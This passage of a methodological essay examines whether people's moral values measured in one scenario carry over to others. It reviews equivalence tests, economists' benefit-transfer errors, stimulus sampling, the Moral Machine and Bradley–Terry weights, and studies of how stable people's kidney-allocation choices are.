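This argument supports the study's conclusion better than just noting that the rates were equal. It also removes some false precision, because under these assumptions chance would typically produce a gap of around 1.4 points even if participants treated both kinds of card identically. It is therefore partly luck that the gap was only 0.1 points.

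The result depends on the even split, though. If only one showing in ten was of a card from another scenario, the 90% margin grows to about 4.9 points and the vote barely passes. If it was one in twenty, the margin is about 6.7 points and the vote fails. An uneven split is quite possible, because the software chose cards for their similarity to the participant's own.

### Choosing the margin

The mathematics doesn't require a margin of 5 points. By convention, drug regulators and manufacturers use 20% of the value they are comparing against. Kristofersson and Navrud want each field to set its own standard according to how people will use the result. A larger error is acceptable in a rough cost-benefit analysis than in a court's calculation of compensation for an oil spill. Similarly, a developer who uses a moral graph to suggest topics for a chatbot could accept a wider margin than one who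 uses it to decide what the chatbot tells a pregnant teenager.

For a selection rate, the margin must also be small compared with the difference between the controls. If fitting controls are selected 70% of the time and unfitting ones 10%, a gap of 5 points means that cards from other scenarios fit about 8 percentage points less often than cards from the participant's own (5/60). If the controls are selected 40% and 37% of the time, the 3-point range between them is narrower than a 5-point margin, and even a set of cards that fit nothing would pass. An equivalence test without control cards can therefore pass even when selection rates barely differ between cards that fit and cards that don't.

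Researchers must also fix the margin before they see the results. Otherwise, with the interval above, they could get a pass by choosing any margin over 3 points or a failure by choosing 2.

### How far off economists' transfers are

Economists have had time to collect a record of how well their transfers work. They measure each one by its transfer error:

transfer error = |transferred value − value measured at the new place| ÷ value measured at the new place × 100%

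Kaul, Boyle and colleagues gathered 1,071 such errors from 31 studies in *What can we learn from benefit transfer errors?* (2013), the largest review of the subject cited here. The median error was 39%. Kaul and colleagues' slides on the same work give a much higher mean, 172%, because a few transfers went badly wrong, with a maximum error of 7,496%. Without the most extreme 14% of cases, the mean drops to 42%. Errors vary widely even within one activity, from 0 to 577% in a study of fishing that appears in the Danish Environmental Protection Agency's *Practical tools for value transfer in Denmark* (2007).

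Some of this error does not come from transfer. Rosenberger and Stanley (2006), in *Measurement, generalization, and publication*, separate measurement error, which is already present in the original estimate, from generalisation error, which comes from applying the estimate elsewhere. *Practical tools for value transfer in Denmark* describes a test of survey values for respiratory illness in five European countries. The average transfer error was 38%, but the researchers calculated that random sampling alone would have produced an error of 16% even if people in all five countries had held identical values. Researchers need the same kind of baseline to judge whether a moral value really changes between scenarios, and they can estimate it by repeating questions.

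Kaul and colleagues found that copying a value from one site to another works better when the sites are geographically similar. Economists can instead transfer a function, an equation that predicts the value from features such as income and water quality, and fill in the features of the new site. The evidence on whether this works better is mixed. Kaul and colleagues found that functions outperformed copied values, but an older survey of seven studies, cited in the Danish guidelines, found errors of around 20–40% for copied values and as high as 225% for functions. Bateman, Brouwer and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results in *Making benefit transfers work*. They recommend copying the value when the sites are similar and using a function when they are not.

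For moral values, copying would mean assuming that a card's rating in the abortion scenario also holds in the homework scenario. To use a function instead, researchers would identify the features of a scenario that make the value matter, such as who has to live with the decision, and predict the rating from those. If the economists' experience is a guide, copying may work well enough between two requests for family advice but badly between family advice and a question about a riot.

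Two situations can also seem more alike than they are. *Guidance to Enhance the Validity and Credibility of Environmental Benefit Transfers*, a set of recommendations for economists, gives the example of an increase in the number of bowhead whales. The same increase benefits Native communities in the Arctic who hunt the whales for food and tourists who go to watch them, but for such different reasons that economists would learn little about its value to one group from its value to the other. Two scenarios that share a topic, or even a card, can be similar in the same superficial way.

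Applying the formula to the moral graph vote would give an error of 0.1/38.3, or about 0.3%, which is not comparable to the much larger errors typical in economics. Economists check a value from one place against the value of the same thing in another. The moral graph study averaged over many cards and compared two groups of them. A fair comparison would follow each card separately.

| Invented example | Rate in abortion scenario | Rate in homework scenario | Transfer error |
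|---|---|---|---|
| Card A | 50% | 30% | 67% |
| Card B | 30% | 50% | 40% |
| Average of both cards | 40% | 40% | 0% |

Each card's selection rate would poorly predict its rate elsewhere, even though the average stays the same. The example also shows a weakness of the formula. Both cards moved by 20 points, but card A has the larger error because the formula divides by the new rate, and card A's new rate is smaller. For selection rates, the gap in percentage points is a better measure to report.

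The guidance for economists also warns that two estimates can agree because they share a bias. Researchers who test a benefit transfer often design both surveys together and give them identical features, which a real transfer would not have. The warning applies to the vote in the moral graph study, because the same chatbot interviewed everybody and could have introduced such a bias.

### Three scenarios are a small sample

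The equivalence test above covered only three scenarios: the abortion, homework and January 6 messages. It treated the participants as a sample of Americans, but it treated these messages as if they were the only situations of interest, even though an alignment target is meant to apply to many more.

The distinction is familiar from research on language and the brain. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* describes a hypothetical paper that could have either of two titles. The first would say that three particular nouns, such as "chair", set off a stronger response in one brain region than three particular verbs, such as "run". The second would say this of nouns and verbs in general, which is a claim about thousands of words that nobody tested. To support it, the researchers have to allow for the possibility that other nouns and verbs would have behaved differently.

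Psychologists have long known this but often ignored it. The best-known statement of the argument is a 1973 paper by Clark. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), Judd, Westfall and Kenny complained that researchers still seldom took the sampling of stimuli into account in their analyses. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments of this kind and found that tests which allow for variation among people or among items, but not both, can in extreme cases produce false positives at ten times the intended rate or more. A test with a nominal 5% false-positive rate would then report an effect at least half of the time when none exists.

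For the vote, the relevant quantity is how much the gap between the two selection rates differs from one scenario to the next. No published figure exists. Suppose the standard deviation is 5 points, so that a gap of 5 points in either direction would be unremarkable in any one scenario even if the average gap over all scenarios were zero. Suppose also that each scenario attracts so many voters that their sampling error is negligible. With n scenarios, the margin of error for the average gap is

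t × 5/√n

where t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom, which allows for the fact that researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from those same n scenarios.

| Scenarios | 95% margin | 90% margin | Can a gap near zero pass with a 5-point equivalence margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.4 points | 8.4 points | No |
| 10 | 3.6 points | 2.9 points | Yes |
| 30 | 1.9 points | 1.6 points | Yes |

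The vote that passed above fails with three scenarios. Recruiting more people wouldn't change this, because the calculation already assumes an unlimited number of voters. The uncertainty comes from not knowing how a fourth scenario would turn out.

The 5 points are only an assumption, which the researchers could replace with an estimate from the gaps in the three scenarios. Given an average gap of 0.1, the vote would pass if the standard deviation of the three gaps was below about 2.9 points. That would take some luck, because with 1,000 showings in each scenario, chance alone would make the gaps vary by about 3 points.

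Large gaps in individual cases can average out to almost zero. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, reanalysed a study in which 105 undergraduates repeatedly chose a partner for a task from four photographs. The study had reported that an expansive "power pose" made no difference to how often participants chose Black partners, and the average rates for the two poses were 23% and 22%. But for individual photographs the pose changed the rate by 12.7 points on average, some upwards and some downwards. Students chose one man 47% of the time in a closed pose and 13% in an expansive one. About half of the photographs had individually significant effects, so chance cannot easily explain the variation. The pooled rates in the moral graph study could also be averages of gaps this large.

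Simonsohn and his co-authors argue that five to ten well-chosen stimuli are often enough, and that researchers should worry less about whether their stimuli represent all the others and more about whether the effect has the cause they think it has. Simonsohn gives the example of a study with 20 pairs of stories about people who reveal someone else's secret. On average, participants found revealing the secret more acceptable when the secret act was intentional, but only 11 of the 20 pairs showed a significant effect. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, and Simonsohn suspects that participants wanted to get him help. If so, that story measured concern rather than a wish to punish. Adding another 200 stories would have made the average more precise but would not have revealed this.

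He is right that researchers should look at every scenario separately, and a plot of the individual gaps would improve any voting test. But his advice on the number of scenarios suits experiments about causes. The moral graph study's claim covers situations that nobody has been asked about yet, so it depends on whether the tested scenarios resemble the untested ones. Using few scenarios can also weaken a test of causes. According to *Stimulus Sampling and Social Psychological Experimentation* (1999), failing to sample stimuli threatens construct validity too, meaning that it leaves doubt about what an experiment measured. If one message about abortion represents all requests for advice, nobody can separate people's values about giving advice from their opinions about abortion.

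Random sampling is difficult because no list of all moral situations exists. Researchers could sample from real user messages to a chatbot, which are a well-defined population, but the sample would include very few rare and dangerous situations. Sampling separately from several groups of scenarios, including a group of rare ones, would mostly solve this problem.

### A model with people, cards and scenarios

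Researchers can allow for all these sources of variation at once with a mixed logistic model. Such a model predicts the probability p that a given participant selects a given card in a given scenario:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a + b·X + participant + card + scenario + g·X

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every predicted probability between 0 and 1. X is 1 if the card came from another scenario and 0 if it came from this one. The constant a sets the general level. The equivalence test examines b, the average gap between the two kinds of card.

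The remaining terms are "random effects". The model treats the study's participants, cards and scenarios as draws from larger populations and estimates how much the members of each population vary. The participant term accounts for some people selecting more cards than others. The card term accounts for each card's general appeal, so that a warmly worded card doesn't count as evidence of transfer merely because people like it in every scenario. The scenario term accounts for participants selecting more cards of every kind in some scenarios than in others.

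The most important term for transfer is g, which has a different value for each scenario and so lets the gap vary. A model with the plain scenario term but without g still assumes the same gap in every scenario, so its interval is too narrow. With only three scenarios, the model has almost no data for estimating how much g varies, and may well estimate that variation as zero.

The output is in log-odds, so it has to be converted to percentage points. Near a selection rate of 38%, a change of 0.21 in log-odds is about 5 percentage points. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons?*, a tutorial for psychologists, explains the same approach for measurements on a continuous scale and says its real advantage over simpler tests is that the results can generalise to new stimuli.

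### A better voting test

A test that met these objections would start with about thirty scenarios taken from real chatbot conversations. Researchers would sort the conversations into groups, such as personal advice, factual questions and tasks that affect third parties, and draw several at random from each. They would then interview people about each scenario to produce the cards, and record every scenario in which a card came up. If a card came up both in the voter's own scenario and elsewhere, they would count it separately and leave it out of both rates.

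A separate group of 1,000 people would vote. The researchers would assign each voter two scenarios at random, because people who choose their own may pick those they feel most strongly about. For each scenario, the voter would see six cards in random order: two from that scenario, two from other scenarios, one control that clearly fits and one that clearly doesn't. The software would draw the four non-control cards at random, without filtering for similarity or popularity. Voters could select any number of cards, including none. Across the study, every card would appear both in its own scenario and in others, so the researchers could use the model to compare how often voters select the same card in each setting.

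This design shows each kind of ordinary card 4,000 times. If selection rates are again near 38% and the true gap varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 5 points, the 90% margin of error on the average gap is about 2.4 points, not counting any further variation among people and cards. If the true average gap were zero, the study would pass a 5-point equivalence test about nine times in ten.

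Before collecting any votes, the researchers would publish the margin and the rules for reading the result. They would check the controls first. Unless the fitting controls beat the unfitting ones by, say, 30 points, the researchers can't distinguish fit from habit and the study is inconclusive. If the controls pass, a 90% interval entirely within 5 points of zero counts as transfer of relevance, on average, across scenarios of the kinds sampled. An interval entirely beyond 5 points counts as a failure. With any other interval, the researchers would need more scenarios or more voters.

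They would also publish the gap for each scenario, whatever the average turned out to be. With about 67 voters per scenario, each gap would be rough, with a standard error of around 6 points, but a scenario in which people rejected nearly every value from other scenarios would still stand out. A developer could then interview people about that scenario directly instead of using values from other scenarios.

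## Forced choices between outcomes: estimating what people weigh

An approval vote can show that people consider a value relevant, but not how much of another value they would give up for it. To estimate that, researchers make people choose between two outcomes, each of which leaves someone worse off, and repeat the question with details that vary at random. If people keep saving the younger person whatever else changes, age must matter a lot to them.

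According to *How does the method change what we measure?*, a comparison of virtual reality and text surveys about traffic dilemmas, such studies can supply initial numbers for formal models of decisions, though they aren't meant to be a blueprint for self-driving cars. Those numbers are useful in other dilemmas only if people weigh outcomes similarly there.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a website to ask people around the world what a self-driving car should do when its brakes fail and it can't avoid killing someone. In one dilemma, if the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it. Visitors click on the outcome they prefer, and a full session has 13 dilemmas.

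The website varied nine factors: whether the potential victims were humans or pets; their number, age, gender, fitness and social status; whether they were passengers or pedestrians; whether the pedestrians were crossing lawfully; and whether the car had to swerve to spare them. Combining a dozen such preferences gives millions of possible dilemmas, so each visitor saw only a small selection. Awad and colleagues collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

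Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. They moderately favoured people who crossed lawfully. The preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a cluster of mostly Latin American countries. The visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries as a proper survey sample would.

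### From choices to weights

Awad and colleagues summarised each factor by its average marginal component effect, or AMCE. This is the average change in the chance that people choose an option when one of its features changes and everything else stays the same. For age, it is

AMCE = Σ P(z) × [P(spared | young, z) − P(spared | elderly, z)]

where z is one combination of all the other features, P(z) is the share of dilemmas with that combination, and Σ means adding up over all the combinations. Because the features vary at random, the young and the elderly don't differ systematically in anything else, and researchers can estimate the effect by subtracting one rate from the other.

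The AMCE for age, which is the difference between the rates at which visitors spared the young and the elderly, was 0.49. If each of these dilemmas set young people against elderly ones, the two rates add up to 100%, so visitors spared the young about 74.5% of the time and the elderly about 25.5%.

The Bradley–Terry model describes single dilemmas instead of an average over many. It gives each option a strength, s, and predicts that people will choose A over B with probability

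P(A over B) = s_A ÷ (s_A + s_B)

To connect strengths with features, researchers usually assume that the logarithm of the strength is a weighted sum of the features. The model then becomes

log(P ÷ (1 − P)) = w₁(A₁ − B₁) + w₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

where A₁ and B₁ are the values of the first feature in the two options and w₁ is its weight. If people spare the young 70% of the time when nothing but age differs, the weight of being young is log(70/30), or about 0.85.

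These strengths measure how reliably people choose an option, so an option that is only slightly better can have a much higher strength. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, point out that if people prefer a young patient to an old one with probability 0.9, it doesn't follow that society gains nine times as much from treating the young one. They were criticizing a project by Freedman and colleagues, who derived weights for eight types of kidney patient from the choices of 289 online workers and then used the weights as measures of benefit. Similarly, if 99% of people take £101 over £100, the model gives the larger sum 99 times the strength, though it is worth only 1% more.

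Weights also shrink when people answer less consistently. If tired participants make more mistakes, the share of choices favoring the young might fall from 70% to 60% even though nobody values youth any less. Researchers who compare weights from two sets of scenarios should therefore compare the ratios between weights as well as their sizes. If age has 80% of the weight of lawfulness in both sets, their relative importance has carried over.

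### An average belongs to its mix of scenarios

Suppose people spare the young 70% of the time when everyone crosses lawfully, but only 45% of the time when the young cross against the light and the elderly don't. The overall rate then depends on how many dilemmas of each sort the researchers include.

| Everyone crosses lawfully | Only the young cross against the light | Young spared overall |
|---|---|---|
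| 90% of dilemmas | 10% of dilemmas | 67.5% |
| 20% | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 90% | 47.5% |

People judge each dilemma the same way throughout the table. But researchers using the first mix would report a clear preference for the young, and those using the last would report a slight preference for the elderly.

The Bradley–Terry weights explain the reversal. Being young has a weight of 0.85, as before. When only the young break the law, the log-odds of sparing them are log(45/55), or −0.20, so crossing against the light must have a weight of about −1.05. Both weights are the same in every row, but in the last row the young are nearly always the ones breaking the law, so the −1.05 usually outweighs the 0.85.

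Careful experimenters prevent this by assigning each group's legal status independently of its age, so that the elderly jaywalk as often as the young. With the weights above, people would then spare the young between 68% and 70% of the time, however common jaywalking was. But if children run into the road more often than pensioners do in real accidents, the experiment will overstate how often people would want a car to spare the young.

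If the weight of one feature depends on another, its average effect depends on which dilemmas the study includes, even when the features vary independently. For example, if people cared about age only when both groups were the same size, the average effect of age would rise with the share of such dilemmas in the study.

De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai make this argument in political science, where researchers use AMCEs to study how voters choose between imaginary candidates. They recommend averaging over the combinations of features that real candidates have. Nobody has equivalent information for car accidents, and Awad and colleagues call the frequency of these dilemmas "extremely hard to estimate".

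A change in an average is therefore poor evidence that a value failed to carry over, since the mix of dilemmas may have changed while the weights stayed the same, as in the table. An unchanged average is also poor evidence that the value carried over, because changes in different dilemmas can cancel out. Researchers who compare two sets of scenarios should match similar dilemmas and compare people's choices within the matched dilemmas.

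Matching is impossible for features that a study leaves out. The Moral Machine dilemmas contain no probabilities or degrees of harm, although Awad and colleagues accept that cars will more often have to divide up a risk than choose a certain victim. *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* reports experiments where people were more likely to favour saving pedestrians as the risk to them rose. The Moral Machine also didn't offer the option of the car staying in its lane and making an emergency stop. Participants in a survey described in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a review of the debate about self-driving cars, wanted this as the default, whether or not it led to the best outcome.

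Some researchers use the nine averages as a standard for machines. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, had 75 configurations of language models judge thousands of new dilemmas with the same nine factors, and measured how far each model's averages were from the human ones. The comparison is fair only if the models and the people judged a similar mix of dilemmas. Even then, a model could match people's average for age but save the young whether or not they were crossing legally, while people would make an exception for jaywalkers.

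### Averages and majorities

Averaging over people causes a similar problem. Suppose 60 out of 100 people spare the young in 45% of dilemmas, and the other 40 spare them in 90%. The group as a whole spares the young 63% of the time, which gives an AMCE of 0.26, even though most of its members spare the elderly more often. The minority has more influence on the average because its members choose by age in nearly every dilemma.

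Abramson and colleagues warned political scientists that a positive AMCE doesn't mean that a majority prefers the feature. Bansak and colleagues replied that the AMCE still measures how a feature changes a candidate's expected vote share, which matters in elections.

Both are right about the example. If the 100 people voted on one dilemma after another, the young would receive 63% of the votes on average. If they voted once on a general rule about whom to favour, the elderly would win by 60 to 40. A developer who wants a single rule needs the second result, which the AMCE doesn't provide.

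The Moral Machine data contain some evidence against a split of this kind. Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about their age, education, gender, income, politics and religion. Awad and colleagues divided them into two groups by each characteristic and found that both groups always leaned the same way on average. Men, for example, favoured sparing women, though less strongly than women did. But these averages may hide disagreement within each group.

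### When people would rather not choose

A forced choice makes people express a preference even when they don't want to. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this matters with 2,352 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned about half to a simplified Moral Machine, in which participants had to decide which of two groups a car should kill to save the other. The rest could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally.

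Among those who had to pick a group, 87.7% saved women over men. Among those with the third option, 97.9% chose equal treatment.

In a Bradley–Terry model, the forced answers would give women about seven times the strength of men (87.7/12.3). But nearly everyone who was given the option of having the car ignore gender chose it. These results are compatible, because someone may believe that gender shouldn't matter and still feel faintly inclined to save the woman. If the options differ only in gender, that person will choose the woman every time, and the data will show a strong preference that the person would rather the car ignored.

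People might have chosen equal treatment only because the wording didn't mention killing, so in a second study Bigman and Gray described the third option as a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose it when the groups differed in gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) or social status (84.7%). But when the groups differed in whether they obeyed the law, 53.1% preferred to spare the law-abiding.

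In a third study, 89.9% of participants would rather allow a self-driving car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, on the road than one that also considered age, gender and status.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving had already ruled out distinctions based on personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues noted that this clashed with their results, and they expected a strong backlash if a car ever sacrificed children. They also wrote that policymakers don't necessarily have to follow public opinion. In their published reply to Bigman and Gray, they restated that the original study aimed to make policymakers aware of what citizens prefer in critical situations.

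The forced format can still produce an egalitarian result. A visitor who wanted to ignore gender could, for example, always keep the car on course. As long as women and men stood in its path equally often, these answers would produce a gender effect of zero. But the visitor would have to think of such a rule and follow it for 13 dilemmas, whereas Bigman and Gray's participants only had to tick a box. Their format seems better for asking how to program a car, because an engineer can leave gender out of the program.

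Kidney studies have let people flip a coin instead of choosing a patient. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with people who had decided which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. When the coin flip was available, people used it in dilemmas of all kinds. The models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, rarely did, even when the researchers replaced the mention of a coin with more explicit wording.

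The alternative wordings show that a coin flip can mean that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that they are too similar to choose between, or that the person needs more information. A Bradley–Terry model handles similar patients well because it gives them nearly equal strengths and so predicts a nearly even split. It would also predict an even split for someone torn between two very different patients, and for someone who can't decide without a fact that the question left out. If these people have to choose, researchers can't tell the cases apart from their answers.

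Dickerson and colleagues also trained models on people's decisions. The trained models began to choose the coin, but often in different cases than people did. More than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and they did not flip in more than three quarters of the cases where the person had.

### Reasoning that fixed weights miss

Using a weighted sum also assumes something about how people reason. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans as they decided who should get a kidney. The participants compared three pairs of patients, described by the years of life they would gain, their dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, time on the waiting list and serious crimes.

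Some participants reasoned much as the model assumes. They gave each patient points for favourable features and counted some features more than others. Many said that assigning weights came closest to what they did, although they could only say which features mattered more, not by how much.

But half of the participants used thresholds or treated a feature in other ways that a fixed weight can't represent. One asked whether a patient had any dependents but ignored the number, reasoning that losing a parent causes enormous suffering whether there is one child or two. Some considered time on the waiting list important only once it reached about five years, having learned that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Another looked first at the years of life gained and considered dependents only if the patients were close on that measure. Two participants counted child dependents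 only if the children, or the patient, were young.

To see what can go wrong, suppose the participant who ignored the number of dependents gives a weight of 1 to having any dependents and no extra weight to having more than one.

| Comparison | Real rate for the patient with more dependents | Prediction with one fixed weight per dependent |
|---|---|---|
| One dependent against none | 73% | 62% |
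| Two dependents against one | 50% | 62% |

The predictions come from a linear model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison. It predicts the average correctly but gets both comparisons wrong. In a hospital where most patients have children, it would predict a preference for larger families that this participant never had. The estimated weight would fail there even though the participant's value had stayed the same.

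Using fixed weights also means assuming that people know what they value before the questions begin. During the interview, four of the 20 participants changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One first dismissed working hours, then began using them as a sign of how good the patient's life would be after the transplant. Six expressed doubt about their decisions, and some of them said more information could change their answers.

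These interviews probably exaggerate the difficulty of ordinary cases. Keswani and colleagues took two of the three comparisons from an earlier study because people had found them hard and had often changed their answers. When every important feature favoured the same patient, participants decided quickly, and almost any sensible set of weights would have predicted the choice. Still, the hard cases matter most for transfer, because the choice depends on the exact weights. The explanations people give may also differ from what actually moved them.

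Researchers can add thresholds and interactions to a model, but each addition requires more answers from every participant, and most studies ask only a few questions.

### Letting fitted models vote

Noothigattu and colleagues used the weights to decide dilemmas that nobody had judged. They fitted a separate model to each of 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors and decided the dilemmas by a vote among the models. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) calls this approach virtual democracy.

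They described every outcome, x, by 23 features, mostly counts of characters such as girls, male executives and dogs. Each voter i has a list of 23 weights, βᵢ, and the score of an outcome is the weighted sum βᵢ·x. The probability that the voter prefers x to another outcome, z, is

P(x over z) = Φ(βᵢ·(x − z))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a difference in scores into a probability much as the Bradley–Terry formula does. The researchers chose the weights that made each voter's actual answers most probable. A car can't consult 1.3 million models in a split second, so they averaged all the weights in advance. In an emergency, the car would pick the outcome with the highest score under these average weights.

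They also proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters for this averaged model. Any rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for gaining support, will accept the highest-scoring option as a winner.

The second step of the procedure, learning each voter's preferences "over all possible alternatives", assumes that those preferences transfer between situations. Weights inferred from a handful of dilemmas have to hold in every dilemma a car could encounter, including those unlike any the voter saw. They also have to add up the same way in every case, without the thresholds and interactions that people described in the kidney interviews.

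The average voter had answered only about 14 questions. With so few answers and 23 weights, many different sets of weights will usually fit the same person's answers perfectly but predict different choices in new dilemmas. Noothigattu and colleagues measured the effect in simulations where they knew each voter's true weights. With ten features and 30 answers per voter, the fitted models picked the right winner out of five options 84.3% of the time. With 20 features, this fell to 74.6%.

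They acknowledge that 14 answers may be too few and mention two remedies. One is to ask more questions, as in a related project on distributing donated food, where many voters answered up to 100. The other is to assume that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so the model can fill gaps in one person's answers with what other people tend to prefer. This improves predictions, but each voter's model then partly represents other people.

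The system's averaged model picked the same winner as the separate voter models in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% of those with ten. Averaging the weights therefore loses little. But both sides of the comparison are models, so it doesn't test the transfer assumption or show whether the real voters would have agreed. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows what the 1.3 million visitors would choose. Finding out would require the same people to answer dilemmas that weren't used to fit the models.

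Averaging may also be unfair to people whose weights differ from most others'. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* proposes applying a voting rule to the separate output of each model to try to reduce such concerns. In its test on the Moral Machine data, each model represents a country instead of an individual.

Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise in individual answers to cancel out over so many voters. Random errors will cancel out, but not errors that push everybody in the same direction. If most visitors slightly favour women when they have to choose, the average weight for women will be higher than for men, and the car will save the woman in every dilemma that is otherwise equal. Bigman and Gray's participants asked for a car that ignores gender, and a model fitted to forced choices cannot capture that request.

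## Asking the same question again: the limit that unstable answers set

Some of the Moral Machine visitors whose answers Noothigattu and colleagues modelled would probably have answered the same dilemmas differently a week later.

Unstable answers complicate any test of transfer. Suppose 100 people judge two scenarios, and 30 of them favour self-determination in one but not in the other. If 24 people in 100 change their answer when they get the same scenario twice, most of those 30 changes might have happened even if the scenario had stayed the same. The 30 changes therefore don't show that the value failed to carry over for 30 people.

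### Ten sessions of kidney choices

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how often people change their answers to identical moral questions. They asked online participants which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs of patients per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Most pairs were random, but six appeared in every session. The researchers varied the patients' positions on the screen and the order of their features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise.

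Study One described the patients by four features, including alcohol consumption and past crimes, and showed each repeated pair once per session. Study Two used five, including years of life gained, elderly dependents and time on the waiting list, and showed each repeated pair twice. Boerstler and colleagues analysed only the people who gave at least 300 of the 600 answers (19 of 30 in Study One and 52 of 82 in Study Two). People who drop out are probably less careful than people who stay, so ordinary survey respondents may give less stable answers than these results suggest.

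Stability here means the share of times a person made their more common choice. Someone who picked the same patient 8 times out of 10 was 80% stable, and the lowest possible score is 50%.

| Repeated pairs | Study One | Study Two |
|---|---|---|
| Three uncontroversial pairs | About 99% each | 99.0%, 99.6%, 99.4% |
| Three pairs meant to divide people | 95.3%, 93.9%, 89.7% | 85.8%, 86.4%, 87.9% |

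In Study One, only the last of the three pairs divided people. In each of the other two, more than 90% of answers favoured the same patient.

In one controversial pair from Study Two, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, has an elderly dependent and has waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three. The first patient got 53% of the choices. Most participants had a fairly firm choice but disagreed with one another about it. Answers to this pair were 86% stable on average, whereas someone who decided by tossing a coin 20 times would appear about 59% stable, because one patient would usually come up slightly more often by chance.

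Individuals varied widely around the averages. On the controversial pairs, individual stability ranged from 50% to 100%, with a standard deviation of about 14 points. Only 5 of the 52 people gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. In Study Two, participants had to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, averaging 11 to 14 seconds compared with 9 to 10 for the rest. Answers could be stable even when the patients differed in many ways. People were 99% stable on one uncontroversial pair that differed in all five features.

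Difficulty was a better predictor of stability. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and treated a choice as harder when the two patients' scores were closer together. On the controversial pairs, people's answers tended to be more stable when the scores were further apart, with a correlation of 0.43. This makes weights harder to estimate, because the close cases, where answers are less stable, are also the most informative about where a person's preference switches from one patient to the other.

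### Comparing whole sessions

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and had it predict the person's choice in every possible pair, 5.76 million of them in Study Two. They counted how often two models agreed. As a benchmark, they simulated a perfectly consistent chooser who always gave the kidney to whoever had waited longer, settled ties by the number of elderly dependents, and so on through the five features.

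| Models compared in Study Two | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Same simulated chooser, different sessions | 88.6% | 89.3% |
| Same person, different sessions | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Different people | 73.4% | 77.7% |

Logistic regression uses fixed weights, while a random forest can also represent thresholds and interactions. Even the simulated chooser scores below 100%, because each session contains different random pairs, and too few for any model to recover a rule perfectly. The practical maximum is therefore about 89%, and real people were 7 to 9 points below it.

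Boerstler and colleagues take the shortfall as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions, but answering some close pairs at random would also reduce agreement. Even if a person's priorities stayed the same, the model for each session would learn from different random answers. The simulated chooser is a demanding standard because it never answers at random and follows an unusually tidy rule.

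They also find it surprising that people agreed with themselves only 5 or 6 points more often than with strangers. However, they compared strangers using models trained on all of each person's sessions, up to ten times as much data as a single session, which makes the models less erratic. If they had used one session per person, strangers would presumably have agreed less often and the gap would have been wider.

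### Did people change their minds?

When someone thinks a question over and reaches a new view, the new answer should usually last. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong checked this with the people who had rated six sacrificial dilemmas twice, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway railway car from killing five others. On average, 14% had switched sides on a dilemma, ranging from 8% for one about a surgeon to 20% for one about a gas leak.

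About a week later, 241 of them rated the dilemmas a third time. The odds of switching sides were about five times as high for those who had already switched once, so many of the new answers did not last. Only 16% of participants reported that thinking about a dilemma or discussing it had changed their mind, and these people accounted for less than a fifth of the switches. Such self-reports aren't very reliable, but together the results suggest that most switches did not reflect a considered change of mind.

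Results were more mixed in a larger kidney study, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 404 people who had completed at least three of five sessions. Each patient had eight features, and six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and were less stable on pairs with more trade-offs.

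Keswani and colleagues argue that these changes in people's answers are not just random noise, because people wavered more when they found a pair difficult, used many features or deliberated for longer. The link with difficulty doesn't establish this, because a Bradley–Terry model with fixed weights and random noise also predicts that people will waver most when two patients are close in score.

Agreement between models from two sessions fell slightly as the interval between the sessions grew (a rank correlation of −0.12). If people had fixed priorities and a constant amount of noise, the interval would make no difference.

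The researchers then split participants at the median on two measures: how steadily they answered the repeated pairs, and how well the models of their successive sessions agreed. The 153 people who were unstable on both kept changing how much importance they gave to each feature. The 147 who were stable on both gradually relied more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they cared about, or grown tired and looked for a shortcut. Their choices alone can't show which explanation is right, but the explanation affects which choices a developer should use.

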